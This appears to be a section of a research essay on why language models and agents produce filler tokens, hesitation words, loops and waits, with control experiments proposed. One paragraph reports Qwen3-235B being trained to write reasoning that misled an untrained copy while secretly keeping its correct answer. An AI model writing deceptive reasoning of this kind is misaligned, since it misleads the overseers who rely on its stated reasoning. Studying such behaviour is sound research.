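Placing filler tokens before the question provides a simple control. The model can't use these tokens to work on the question, because attention at each token has no access to later ones. If filler helps by giving the model more tokens in which to work on the problem, it should help only when it comes after the question.

Brauer and colleagues found this pattern on their tasks, where filler before the question brought no gain. But *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from putting long rows of characters such as slashes, which could not have contained any work on the problem, before maths questions. One model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems, averaged over five runs, rose from 72.3% to 74.6% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B).

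Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to a side effect of the meaningless tokens, which draw a little attention from the meaningful ones and so shift activations in the first layer away from zero. When they shifted those activations directly, without adding any tokens, they got similar improvements. This is good evidence that the gains in their tests were an artefact of how the extra tokens changed the network's processing of the question, and that the tokens did no useful calculation of their own.

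Baherwani and colleagues ran a more direct test on Qwen3-235B. They blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still improved results on multiplication without worked examples. The model could not have used the filler tokens to compute with the particular numbers, so the benefit in this case must have had some other cause, perhaps a change in position or in the spread of attention. The Sokoban test proposed earlier, in which the thinking steps show the wrong level, uses similar logic.

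Other results show that models do calculate in the filler on some tasks. Brauer and colleagues read the activations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token it would produce. They asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The first number (here 74) was most readable at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones, while the total (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable, but the total was missing.

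To check that the model used this information, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the activations at the dots from the first question into the model's run on the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might output, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This kind of transplant, which the Sokoban evidence lacks, shows that the dots held information specific to the question and that the answer depended on it.

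In the task with two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was easy to read produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

These models have about 60 layers, which can be enough to solve a short chain of equations even though each equation depends on the one before. Solving the chain therefore need not contradict the claim that dots add no depth. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with or without the dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They infer that the dots spread out the model's usual single pass and do not work like hidden written reasoning. This comparison is visual and covers one task, but it fits the theory. The extra positions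 may help by giving the model several places to complete the same short calculation.

Neither explanation covers all the results. Models do useful work on the question during some filler, but other filler improves performance even though no such work can happen there. An experimenter can't tell which has happened from a higher score alone.

### Idle output that the model produces itself

The experimenters imposed the filler in nearly all of these tests. It therefore corresponds to the thinking steps in Sokoban, and its benefits don't explain why a model might idle without being made to.

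Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, came slightly closer to doing so, but it used filler only because Brauer and colleagues asked for it. They gave it examples and told it not to reason in words, and it produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 filler numbers raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

Baherwani and colleagues gave training more influence over which filler the model used. They showed Qwen3-235B examples with many kinds of filler, let it write its own, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On multiplication, the model settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps. Using filler raised the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts by only about one percentage point compared with answering without it.

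This result is relevant to pacing because training produced a strong, consistent habit that hardly helped. If a network can acquire such a preference for fruit names, the persistence of an idle action is weak evidence that training kept it for its benefits. The comparison is limited because the training method assigned credit only to the answer tokens and shaped the filler indirectly. In Sokoban, every idle move reduces the return, so training discourages a useless habit more strongly.

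Some output that looks idle has a plausible use. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models trained to reason often begin by repeating part of the question, which lets them process it twice. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, also repeating the prompt significantly improved results in only 5 of 28 tests and worsened them in one. If the models were already repeating the question, they had less to gain from a second copy, just as a Sokoban agent that already paces when necessary would gain less from extra thinking steps.

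Hesitation words such as "Wait" and "However" are harder to interpret. A single "Wait" adds only one more pass through the network, so it can't give the model much extra time by itself. Any large benefit must come from what it leads to, such as a check of the previous step or a new method.

Hanna and Corrado's theory of thought actions suggests how this could work. It treats a language model's reasoning tokens as thought actions, which change the text that later tokens depend on. "Wait" could therefore switch the model from continuing a solution to checking it, much as the letter A sent their grid agent towards one corner. Hanna and Corrado also report that open-source models meet the theory's conditions for reward training to favour thinking.

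A model may also write "Wait" when it has nothing left to check. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited by Baherwani and colleagues, could read a model's final answer from its activations long before the answer appeared in its written reasoning. If a model has already settled on an answer, a later "Wait" may be a habit of style. But a model hasn't always settled on an answer when one can be read early, and checking can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer.

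In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering maths problems correctly while writing reasoning that misled an untrained copy. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then used the word as a cue to go back to the first answer. The word therefore affected the final answer, but the apparent reconsideration after it contributed nothing useful. Because the reward was artificial, the result shows that training can give a hesitation word this function, but not that such words usually have it.

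Experimenters could test the word "Wait" separately from the passage that follows it. To test the word, they could stop a model just before "Wait" and make it choose another token. If the model then checked its work less often and made more mistakes, the word would be useful for triggering checks. To test the passage, they could leave the word in place and replace what follows with the same number of dots. If accuracy fell, the content of the passage must have mattered. If accuracy stayed the same after both changes, the hesitation would look more like an artefact of training.

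Repetitive loops need a different control. A language model that repeats a sentence does not face the same input again, as a memoryless Sokoban agent does when it completes a circle, because the model's text is now longer. The model could therefore leave a loop after the tenth repetition because the longer text changed the probabilities, without having worked anything out. It could also stay in the loop because it has learned to continue patterns, and each repetition makes the pattern more obvious.

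The way a program selects tokens can also contribute to loops. Always taking the most probable token, rather than sampling from the probabilities, gives the model fewer chances to break the pattern. If more random sampling removes a loop and the model answers just as well, the loop was probably an artefact of token selection. A higher success rate from the end of the loop than from its beginning, compared with a control that replaces the repeated text with dots, would be evidence of computation.

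### Agents that wait for the screen

Language models can also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing clicks and keystrokes. When they pause, it is often just to give the computer time to respond.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which the agent takes a screenshot, reasons, acts, and then sleeps for a fixed time before it looks again. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, this delay ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. The programmer sets it, so the model cannot choose how long to wait. The agent may see a half-drawn window if the delay is too short, and it wastes time or misses a brief message if the delay is too long.

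To shorten the delays, Su and colleagues added a small model that watches the screen continuously and wakes the agent once the screen has settled. It can also interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel an outdated click, but it rarely did either on OSWorld. They ran 100 tasks three times. The time spent outside the model's reasoning dropped from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The success rate was 68.0%, compared with 66.3% before, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The agent looked at an unready screen after 2.6% of its actions, down from 9.6%.

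So the agent could lose a third of this waiting time without visible harm, provided the remaining waits ended at the right moments. This fits how such agents work, because the language model runs only when the program calls it. It computes nothing between calls, so sleeping for ten seconds improves its plan no more than sleeping for one. The DRC, by contrast, keeps computing during its idle steps.

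On web pages that change by themselves, an agent's chosen action can become outdated while it reasons, even if it gives no wait command. On 49 tasks with such pages, the small model raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, partly by cancelling outdated actions. In Sokoban, by contrast, the board stays still however long the network takes to choose a move.

### Agents that choose when to plan

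Some language agents can choose to plan without taking an idle action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Crafter, a grid-based survival game described to the model in text. On each turn, the agent outputs an action and can write a plan first. The plan stays in the agent's context until it writes a new one.

They propose that an agent should write a new plan only if:

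E[V(new plan)] − V(old plan) > cost of planning

V is the expected future reward under a given plan, and E is the average over the plans the agent might write. The cost includes the tokens, any delay, and the instability from changing plans too often. Crafter pauses while the model writes, so planning uses tokens but no turns. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, can get extra computation only by taking another step in the game.

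Paglieri and colleagues first made a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, plan at fixed intervals. It did best when it planned some of the time rather than at every step or never. They suggest that constant replanning makes an agent switch between goals and retrace its steps. If so, a language agent's walking back and forth may result from too much planning, whereas the computation account treats it as a way to do more planning.

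A smaller model then learned in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the large model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for the length of its plans. It learned faster than a similar agent trained without plans and reached difficult goals more consistently. After this training, people could replace its plans with their own, and with their guidance it collected diamonds, the last goal in the game. Its success with these replacements shows that it used the written plan when it acted.

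A wait command could help a computer-use agent plan in a similar way. The model does no computation during the wait, but it does when the program calls it again afterwards. It may also have written something before the wait that it can use later. The wait could therefore be useful because it leads to another call, even though the agent appears to be waiting for the screen.

To test this, experimenters could freeze the screen whenever the agent chooses to wait, so that the next screenshot is identical, and compare a long wait, a short wait, and an immediate second call. If waiting helps only by giving the interface time to update, none of the three should help when the screen was already ready. If the extra call itself helps, all three should help about equally, because the length of the wait makes no difference to the model.

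The experimenters should also include a condition in which the agent has to act without the extra call. Otherwise, they could not tell whether all three waits had helped or none had. Next, they could delete the text the agent wrote before the wait. If the benefit disappeared, the agent had been using that text to carry a plan forward. If the benefit remained, the second call was probably enough by itself, either because the model saw the screenshot twice or because it had another chance to choose a good action.
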